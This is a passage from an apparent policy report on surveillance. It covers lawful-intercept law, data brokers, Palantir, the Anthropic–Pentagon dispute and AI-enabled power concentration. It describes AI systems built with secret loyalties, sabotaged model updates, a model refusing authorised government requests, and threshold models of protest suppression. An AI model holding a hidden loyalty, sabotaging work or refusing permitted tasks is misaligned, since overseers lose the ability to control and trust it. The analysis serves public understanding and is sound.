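The majority's reading of the text is plausible, because "switching premises" does not easily cover a company's email system and customer website. But it also means, awkwardly, that section 105 does not protect stored call records, which the hackers took in large numbers. The FCC could have answered its own legal objections by proposing narrower rules and asking for comments. Instead, it chose to rely mainly on the carriers' voluntary promises. Some carriers also face state security laws, and public companies must disclose serious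 breaches to investors, though only after the breaches have happened.

### The dispute over mandated access

Security researchers have opposed built-in access since before CALEA. Their central point is that the technology cannot distinguish good users from bad ones (Schneier, 2024, *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*). An exchange duplicates a call when it receives a valid command, whether a detective, a spy or a corrupt official sent it. Passwords, logs and locked rooms can reduce the risk, but they have to work at every carrier for decades, while an intruder needs to succeed only once. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other computer security experts, adds that access functions make systems more complicated, which leads to new mistakes. These functions also gather in one place data that a spy would otherwise have to collect phone by phone.

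Police argue that some crimes go unsolved without wiretaps. The head of a drug ring may never touch the drugs, and kidnappers may leave no evidence except their calls. A search of a house finds only what is there that day, but a tap can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out. Police also say the alternatives, such as hiding a microphone in somebody's bedroom, are often more intrusive.

The EncroChat case is good evidence that intercepted messages can solve serious crimes. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests worldwide. The case is weaker support for an interception mandate, because the police succeeded without one, by breaking into a single service used mostly by suspects.

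The number of crimes that go unsolved for lack of access is much harder to measure. The FBI told Congress and the public that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even a correct count would not show how often the police solved the case by other means.

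The harm from mandated access is also hard to measure. Thousands of carriers have run intercept systems for decades, and the public knows of only a few serious abuses. This is weak evidence that the systems are reasonably safe, because a system designed to hide taps from nearly everybody will also hide many illegal ones. A failed text message exposed the Greek taps, a leak exposed the Macedonian ones, and Salt Typhoon was inside American carriers for a long time before anyone announced it.

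The three cases also call for different remedies. Better computer security might have kept the intruders out of Vodafone or the American carriers, but it would not have helped in North Macedonia, where the security service was the authorized user. North Macedonia needed an independent company or agency that could refuse to carry out an intercept. CALEA provides a modest version of this safeguard by requiring a carrier employee to take part in activating each intercept.

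The practical dispute today is over encryption. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a message if the customer encrypted it and the carrier has no key. With end-to-end encryption, as in Signal or WhatsApp, only the people talking hold the keys, so a tap on the phone network can't capture readable messages, though it may still show when someone used the app. The FBI has long opposed encryption that locks it out even with a warrant. Yet after Salt Typhoon, not only did Jeff Greene of CISA say, "Encryption is your friend," but the FBI official on the call with reporters also recommended "responsibly managed encryption", a phrase that leaves room for access by warrant.

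Requiring encrypted apps to give the police access would be a larger step than CALEA. A phone network's intercept system exposes that carrier's customers, but a flaw in a global messaging app's access system could expose people in every country where the app operates. Neither the carriers nor the FBI kept intruders away from the records of existing taps. This makes it hard to argue that companies and governments can be relied on to guard such a system, although it does not prove that the system is bound to fail.

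### Whether intercept duties cover ISAC

Integrated sensing and communication (ISAC) would give carriers a kind of information that Congress did not foresee when it passed CALEA. The act's duties concern communications. The U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* defines call-identifying information as dialing or signaling information that shows where a subscriber's communication comes from or goes to. If a mast detects a woman walking to a tenants' meeting without her phone, she has sent and received nothing. The echo from her body also has no content in the ordinary sense. CALEA therefore probably does not require a carrier to build a tap for ISAC, although a court might disagree.

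A carrier that sells sensing as a service could also argue that it provides an information service, which CALEA exempts. The statute defines this broadly as generating, processing or making available information via telecommunications, so drone warnings for an airport might qualify. The exemption does not extend to a carrier's management of its own network. It would therefore not cover echoes that a mast uses only to aim its beams, although those echoes would still not be call-identifying information.

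The case is less clear if the network uses a subscriber's phone as the transmitter or receiver, because the phone and the mast then exchange signals about the measurement. A court would have to decide whether those signals count as a communication by the subscriber, who may not know about them.

Even if carriers have no duty to build a tap, the police could still ask for their sensing data. If a carrier stores its sensing records, a court can order it to hand them over, as courts did with Google's location data. The federal law limiting what carriers may disclose about their customers is written around subscribers, so it may not protect a passer-by who has no phone and no contract with the carrier.

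Russian law is broader, requiring operators to give law enforcement agencies information about subscribers and any other information the agencies need to achieve their aims. That wording could easily cover sensing output without new legislation.

The technical standards could also settle the matter before lawmakers do. 3GPP's intercept specifications start from an identifier, such as a phone number or SIM card, and a person detected only by a radio echo has none. An intercept of sensing data would have to target a place, as a geofence warrant does, and would cover everyone who walked through it. Government agencies take part in the 3GPP group that writes these specifications, and they have time to ask for such a function because the first 6G standard is not due until 2029.

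## Who controls access to the sensing systems

A government can get sensing records through a court order, buy them from a broker, copy them from another agency, or commission a complete system that gives it direct access from the start. Owning the sensor often matters less than controlling the later steps, including how AI interprets the records. In 2026 the US Department of Defense fought the AI company Anthropic over control of that interpretation.

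### The control points of one camera

Suppose the plate reader on the bridge Ines Kowal crosses is one of Flock's. Her town leases the camera and owns the readings, but Flock stores them, supplies the AI that reads the plates, and can change the software for all its customers at once. Police elsewhere can search the readings if the town shares them, and a court can order either the town or the company to hand them over.

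Whoever writes a system's remote updates can add functions that the owner never ordered, a form of control that is easy to overlook. Ericsson did this when its update brought dormant tapping functions to Vodafone Greece. The table lists the main holders of surveillance data or technology in a country like the United States.

| Holder | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network operators | Their customers' phone connections or meter readings, with names and addresses | Other companies' records, and any power to arrest |
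| Equipment makers | Often little, but maintenance access and updates can open up more | Customers' names, and usually a right to the data |
| Camera platforms | Vehicles, and sometimes people on foot, across thousands of towns | The vehicle register, and any power to arrest |
| Data brokers | Locations of phones whose apps share them, plus addresses and purchases | Calls and messages, and people whose phones share nothing |
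| AI companies | Requests to models on their own servers, but often nothing when customers run the models themselves | The sensors and most of the stored data |
| Police | Their own cameras and registers, shared searches, and records obtained by court order | Routine access to most private data |
| Intelligence services | Foreign communications, purchased data and, in some countries, whole phone networks | In many democracies, a free hand at home |
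| Foreign intruders | Whatever they can break into, such as the call records Salt Typhoon stole | Secure access, and police to act on what they learn |

The police can make arrests but hold only part of the data. The companies in the table hold most of it and have no power of arrest. This division acts as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one, until somebody combines the data with the power to arrest.

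### Buying data without a warrant

Data brokers collect and resell personal information, and much of their location data comes from phone apps. When an app has space for an advertisement, it may send the phone's advertising ID and location to an online auction, which passes them to many potential bidders. A bidder can keep the information even if it loses the auction. Anyone with this data can usually work out who owns a phone from where it is at night, even though the advertising ID doesn't include a name.

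The US Federal Trade Commission said in December 2024 that the data broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government agencies. In January 2025 hackers stole data from Gravy, so people other than a broker's customers can also get access to its data.

In September 2025, 404 Media reported that the immigration agency ICE was buying access to Webloc, a tool that uses location data from hundreds of millions of phones. The site later reported that an officer can draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and follow them to other places, such as their owners' homes. The police in the *Chatrie* case obtained a warrant for a similar search, but ICE could buy the data through an ordinary contract.

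Brokers can also hide where their data come from. In 2025, 404 Media revealed that a company owned by major US airlines had sold passengers' flight records to Customs and Border Protection, under a contract that barred the agency from naming the source. That November, the company said it would end the program. In March 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information and has gained valuable intelligence from it.

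Purchased location data have large gaps because they cover only phones with the right apps and permissions. They are better for finding out who was at a protest than for following a particular person all day. An agency can fill some of the gaps with the government's own records.

### Joining government databases

On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records between them. ICE soon asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied the roughly 47,000 it could match. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November. People had given the IRS their addresses to pay taxes, so using them for deportations was function creep.

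Palantir, an American company, sells software that lets users search such records together. It links rows from separate databases to shared objects, such as a person, a vehicle or an address. An officer who opens a person's page can then see a visa file, a car and a past address without knowing which agency recorded each one. In April 2025 ICE gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps the agency choose people to deport and track whether they have left.

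In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool for ICE, called ELITE. It shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each, and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department. The next month, *Wired* reported that a Department of Homeland Security agreement allowed the department's agencies to buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's products and services.

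Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans. It says that its customers own and control their data, and that its software can restrict what each user sees and log every search. This is a fair answer to the fear that Palantir itself is spying on people, but it is less reassuring about the government, because managers at each agency set the permissions. They could give a clerk who can now see only one file access to everything on the platform, without a new sensor or contract.

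### Selling complete surveillance systems abroad

A government without its own technology industry can buy a complete surveillance system from abroad. Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE sell "safe city" packages that combine cameras, networks, analysis software and a police command center, often financed by a loan from a Chinese state bank. A 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research center, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology. That total does not show how many of the cameras work or whether anyone uses the results.

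The buyer's police usually run the system, but the supplier may keep a role through maintenance and training. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. A foreign supplier might also copy data for its own government. This is harder to document because a connection used for spying can look like ordinary maintenance from outside.

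Companies outside China also supply surveillance technology. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan's security services could tap at least 4 million mobile phones at once, through an intercept system that used technology from the German company Utimaco and a monitoring center from Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan's internet firewall came from the Chinese company Geedge Networks and used American and French components. The same month, the Associated Press reported that Chinese police had bought much of the technology behind their surveillance systems from American companies. One country's exporters would therefore achieve little by refusing to sell if others were willing to.

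### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

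These limits were purely contractual. Once the Pentagon had a model on its systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

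On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The Army had used similar pressure on the telegraph company ITT in 1945.

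Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the military makes military decisions and supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But he argued that some domestic mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that current models are too unreliable, and he said such weapons might one day be vital for defense.

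About an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal decision on March 3. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract deal, but the dispute went to court.

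### OpenAI's agreement and its limits

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the evening of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". The first published text ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and tied even that limit to existing legal authorities.

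After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the language of their agreement on March 2 to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

This partly meets Amodei's objection, because it covers lawful purchases. But the new clauses apply to "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who searches bulk data for a foreign suspect and also finds data on Americans might not violate them. OpenAI says that the contract refers to current surveillance laws, so a later change in the law would not weaken its limits. But the published clauses name those laws without excluding later amendments.

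Before the March 2 additions became the basis of the deal, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's account of its surveillance limits misleading at best. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the protections the company described. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to limit how the Pentagon uses its models. It runs the models in the cloud, controls and can update the filters that check their use, and has employees with security clearances working alongside the military. On paper, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more technical control over a deployed model than Anthropic had. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI could use that control to block a request that Pentagon lawyers considered legal.

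### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing its views, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

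The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that argument because Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. She noted that the government was still working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

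The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to avoid tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

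Katsas's concern has some basis. A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, and it will keep refusing them even if the supplier never changes it again. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But these refusals happened openly, and nothing in the California record suggests malice. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, which would reveal many refusals, though perhaps not all.

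The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but does not revive the wider ban that Judge Lin struck down. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

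### Should a supplier have a veto?

Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief on Anthropic's side, but he writes in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that as defense secretary he would probably have turned down the deal too. He imagines Elon Musk supplying satellite internet to the military while reserving the right to cut it off during any war that Congress had not authorized. No army could depend on a service that a private owner might withdraw in the middle of a war, even if the condition sounds reasonable. The supplier would also be interpreting vague terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon."

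There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on.

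These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they do not justify trying to cut a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and several were available.

The best argument for Anthropic's restrictions is that limiting AI to "lawful" uses rules out too little. An agency that legally buys the movements of millions of people and has AI analyze them may break no law. The government also interprets the law first, often in secret. Patel cites the secret reading of "relevant" that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, used in its phone-records program. He doubts that any government would describe its own program as mass surveillance.

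However, a company's terms are a fragile substitute for a better law. Its managers can change them, and if the customer runs the model itself, the company may never learn of a violation. The government can also pressure a company in ways unrelated to the contract. Patel lists permits for the power plants that data centers need, antitrust cases, and contracts with the larger firms that supply AI companies with chips and money.

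Open-weight models make a refusal even less effective, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers without the developer's permission. Patel expects that by 2028 at the latest, open models will support mass surveillance as well as the best models of early 2027. A government could then carry out mass surveillance even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help. This may already be possible for simple tasks, since Patel used the price of open models to estimate the cost of watching every American camera.

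Patel still thinks Anthropic was right to refuse, because its example may help make mass surveillance politically unacceptable. A refusal can also delay harder tasks, such as inferring people's plans from scattered records, for as long as the best closed models stay ahead of open ones. A government that runs its own model still needs data. The carriers, camera companies and brokers that hold it could refuse to supply it, but brokers make their money by selling data.

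## How monitoring could help a small group take and keep power

Access to sensing records is not enough by itself to take control of a country. Several writers have described how AI could let a few people take power, and most treat surveillance as one aid among several, less important than obedient armies and a large lead in AI. Surveillance is mainly useful for keeping opponents from organizing, and simple models of protest show how it could do that with very few arrests.

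### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from a limit on every ruler. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. The authors name three ways in which AI could remove this limit:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. A head of state might insist, as commander in chief, that military robots follow his orders, and nobody might settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
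- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have today's systems build it into the next generation, which would pass it on until an army deployed the result without knowing.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

The paper describes four military routes to a coup: robots under one person's command, robots with a secret loyalty, hacked robots, and a private army built in secret. None of these depends on watching the population. Surveillance plays a part in a slower route called backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time. In extreme cases this ends in an executive coup, for instance when he dissolves the legislature.

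AI-run surveillance helps a leader take and keep power in two ways. First, governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could watch many more people, or enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Second, AI officials would carry out orders that a human official might refuse or report to the press. In the paper's hypothetical example, a president with exclusive access to advanced AI wins landslide elections, monitors the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

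Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors would require much more capable AI than existed then. The two kinds of loyalty would also matter only once governments and armies had given AI important jobs. Surveillance needs much less, since existing models can transcribe calls, describe video and match anonymous accounts to names. A government could therefore have AI surveillance long before it had an AI army.

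### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also wrote the analysis of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, in which seizures of power combine with two slower processes. The first is economic: if AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, governments would lose a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content. She calls the second epistemic interference, a decline in people's ability to understand events and act together. AI development that is secret or too fast to follow could cause it, as could AI advisers that favor the companies that built them. Sensing infrastructure has no particular place in her account, but it could make this problem worse by giving rulers more information about citizens whose own understanding of their rulers was declining.

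She also considers a more hopeful argument, that rulers certain of staying in power forever would have no practical reason to jail critics, although they might still do it out of spite or ideology. She does not find this very convincing. If it is right, surveillance would be most useful to rulers who still fear losing power.

### Amodei's ranking of dangerous actors

Amodei gives surveillance a larger role in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, a month before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. He lists four tools that could help someone seize power or make an autocracy permanent: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and read all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government,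 including people who had never said so, and find "pockets of disloyalty" before they grew. He thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, with no single moment when others would know to respond.

Amodei ranks the actors that worry him, starting with the most dangerous:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state.
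2. Democracies with leading AI industries. They have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them.
3. Undemocratic countries with large data centers, which could seize the computers but could not develop leading models themselves.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the experts and millions of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

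Amodei's ranking covers all four tools together. For surveillance alone, the third group may belong higher, because a government can buy a complete camera system abroad and analyze the video with an open-weight model. Amodei also has a stake in the ranking. His company competes with Chinese developers and sells AI to democratic governments, and he ranks his own industry last, though he admits it is awkward for him to judge it.

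### The case for watching everyone

Pervasive surveillance also has a serious defense. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use it regardless of the punishment, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and governments would have to catch each one beforehand.

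Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Building it would take years, but instructions for a new weapon might spread in hours, so Bostrom considers creating the capability in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

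He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and calls the standby version "turnkey totalitarianism". He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

The economist Bryan Caplan had warned of the opposite danger a decade earlier. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) treats lasting tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. He fears that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could cause this one.

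The disagreement depends on whether a black ball, a technology that destroys civilization by default, is more likely than a tyrant who takes over the system built to stop it. Nobody can measure either probability. But finding bombers and finding strike organizers take almost the same equipment. A system that can find a bomber would probably find an organizer more easily, because an organizer has to contact other people and a bomber can work alone. Only rules about who may search, and for what, could allow the first use and prevent the second.

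### How one arrest can stop a protest

Protests often depend on a few people who are willing to join early. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in terms of each person's threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before that person will join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 protest.

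Now suppose Ines Kowal is the person with threshold 1 and the police detain her that morning. The first protester starts as before, but everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting, so nobody joins. Granovetter instead raised that person's threshold from 1 to 2, which also leaves a single protester. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably conclude that one town was furious and the other was content.

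In this example, removing one person leaves a protest exactly as large as that person's threshold:

| Whom the police remove | How many protest |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| The person with threshold 99 | 99 |
| The person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| The person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| The person with threshold 0 | 0 |

Information can therefore replace a large number of arrests. If the police detained one person at random, the protest would still average about 50 people. They would have to detain about 50 at random to bring the average down to one.

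Sensing records could help estimate a person's threshold for joining a protest. Phone data from an earlier protest would show how many people were already in the square when each person arrived. Someone who came when it was almost empty probably has a low threshold, although she might have come then because she finished work early. Records of small meetings, such as the tenants' meeting that Kowal attended, could identify organizers before any public protest.

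Acting early also allows milder measures than arrest. If Kowal's employer called her in for an extra shift that day, the other people in the square might never learn that someone had deliberately kept her away.

Real crowds are usually harder to stop than Granovetter's. If there were two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, no single arrest would prevent the protest, because the other person with the same threshold could take the arrested one's place. The police would have to find both people willing to go first. Thresholds also change with the issue, the weather and the news, so a list of likely organizers would soon go out of date.

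### What changes when only the ruler knows

The economist Timur Kuran explained that opposition to a repressive government can be hard to see because people often praise policies they hate. He calls this preference falsification. Each person hears mostly praise and underestimates how many others are unhappy. This helped make the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe a surprise to the governments, to foreign experts and to many of the people who took part.

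When people hide their political opinions, a ruler is protected because his opponents do not know how numerous they are, but he is also uncertain about his own support. AI surveillance could reduce his uncertainty without reducing theirs. Suppose that 70 percent of adults oppose the government but each of them believes that only 20 percent do. A ruler who discovers the true figure can move reliable troops to the capital or detain organizers before anyone else realizes how weak he is. He could also withdraw a hated tax, so better information might sometimes lead to concessions instead of arrests.

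The same figure would be dangerous to him if it leaked, because his opponents would learn from it exactly what they had been missing. He would have a strong reason to let very few people see it.

AI might misjudge people's opinions. People who know that software infers their opinions from their behavior can start to fake their behavior as well as what they say, for example by attending official rallies with their phones on and avoiding certain friends. The records would then show obedience, whether or not it was sincere. A ruler could check a prediction that someone will attend a meeting, but he has no reliable way to check a guess about what that person thinks.

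### Deterrence and backlash

A ruler who cannot find the first protester may still be able to prevent a protest by making everyone slightly more afraid. In Granovetter's example of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. If fear of cameras raised every threshold by one, they would run from 1 to 100. Nobody would be willing to start, and the police would not have to arrest anyone.

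Repression can also make people bolder. Suppose the police detain Kowal, and the news angers the other 99 people enough to lower each of their thresholds by one. The person who needed two others now needs only one, the next needs two, and so on, so all 99 protest. Without that anger, the arrest would have left only one protester.

Whether an arrest deters more opposition than it provokes probably depends on how many people learn of it and whether they think it unjust. Good surveillance lets a government replace mass roundups with a few quiet measures, which should cause less anger. But surveillance deters people only if they know about it, and that knowledge can become a grievance, as it did in East Germany. A government that hides its surveillance to avoid this grievance gives up the deterrence.

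### Watching the people who run the state

A ruler can lose power to his own officers, ministers and security chiefs as well as to citizens. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which used only a few battalions. A coup often succeeds because it seems certain to succeed. This is threshold behavior again, since an officer is more willing to join once he expects his colleagues to.

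Officials plotting against a ruler have to recruit colleagues, and each conversation risks exposing them. Suppose a general needs ten officers and each approach has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the plot. The general would recruit all ten undetected about 35 percent of the time. If monitoring raised the chance of exposure to three in ten, the success rate would fall below 3 percent. Watching a few hundred senior officials is also much cheaper than watching a population, so a ruler who lacks the money or staff for mass surveillance could still do it.

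Surveillance also gives the people who run it power over the ruler. The head of a security service who records every minister's calls can learn who is plotting, hide it from the ruler and join the plot. The recordings can also leak, as they did in North Macedonia. A ruler can divide the work among agencies that spy on each other, but each agency then has less data to combine.

Obedient AI would offer another solution. If software analyzed the calls and reported only to the ruler, no analyst could leak them or use them to help a rival. Surveillance and the kind of AI Forethought describes, loyal to one leader, strengthen each other most here. The ruler would still have to trust whoever built the AI, because software secretly loyal to a hidden rival would give that rival the country's most sensitive information.

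### Fewer people to carry out orders

Having information about a population does not guarantee that police and troops will use force against it. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the police and troops waiting there did not shoot, even though the Stasi had plenty of informants.

Amodei argues that today's autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out orders, and people often have limits to their cruelty. Surveillance reduces the number of willing people a government needs, but it still needs some. Suppose a country has 100,000 police officers, of whom only 10,000 would use violence against a crowd. If 500,000 people gather in the capital, each willing officer faces 50 protesters. If the government instead uses surveillance to find the 5,000 main organizers a week earlier, it can send two willing officers to each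 organizer's home in a single night.

The advantage lasts only until the crowd has formed. After that, a list of names is little immediate help, and the ruler needs enough people or machines to disperse the protest. Autonomous weapons could supply that force without the consent of human enforcers, which is why Amodei worries about one person or a handful controlling an army of drones. Surveillance reduces the number of willing enforcers a ruler needs, but reducing it to almost zero would require machines that can use force.

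### Citizens with AI of their own

Citizens as well as governments can use AI. It could help a small opposition group write leaflets, secure its phones or search public records for evidence of corruption. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of many people. A trusted anonymous poll could also reduce Kuran's problem by showing opponents how many of them there are. Under a repressive government, though, people would have to wonder whether the security service was running the poll.

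Amodei replies that defenses will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He fears that even if several great powers kept each other in check, each could still repress its own population. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. This could help a defendant in a country with independent courts, but it would do little for one whose judge had already agreed to convict.

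Even if citizens and governments had equally capable AI models, governments would still have more data. If Kowal and the police used the same AI, only the police could have it search phone records, meter readings and street video. Citizens know some things that governments don't, such as which neighbors they trust, but they would need to share that information to act together, and sharing it could expose them.

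### Taking power and keeping it

State monitoring protects whoever holds office, including an elected government threatened by its generals, because the state can use its sensors against outsiders planning a coup, who can rarely use those sensors themselves. A security chief, a camera company or a foreign intruder might have the data without holding office. They could learn which officers are unhappy or which judges have secrets, but they would still need soldiers or some other means of taking control.

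A leader already in office is in a better position because he may command both the sensors and the police. He can look for material to use to pressure lawmakers and judges, and he can see a protest forming before he cancels an election. In an executive coup, taking power is nearly the same as keeping it, because the leader has to stay in office long enough to dismantle the institutions that could remove him, and surveillance is useful throughout that process.

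Sensing infrastructure therefore helps more with keeping power than with seizing it. The risk is probably greatest where an elected leader who wants to stay in power has inherited a working system, since he could start using it on his first day in office without adding sensors.

It is harder to say how long such a ruler could stay in power. In an excerpt from his chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether that was luck. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and China became less repressive after Mao died and Deng Xiaoping changed course. Better surveillance of ordinary people would not have prevented either outcome.

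*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) groups the historical limits on totalitarian regimes into external competition, internal resistance and succession problems. Surveillance acts directly only on internal resistance. Caplan considers succession the key to a long-lived regime, and surveillance might help a little with it by letting a ruler watch possible heirs for years. But an heir who has behaved perfectly under surveillance may behave differently after taking power, when no superior is watching. Caplan also suggests, in a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, that a totalitarian government might use genetic tests instead of searching for skeptical thoughts.

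Clare suggests that a regime might avoid this problem by building its ideology and goals into a lasting AI system. That would take far more than sensors, and in his article for 80,000 Hours he puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what he calls a highly simplified calculation. Both his estimate and Caplan's concern regimes that might last a thousand years or more. A much smaller change, such as surveillance keeping a ruler in office for 30 years instead of 10, is much more likely.

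## What studies show about surveillance and political control

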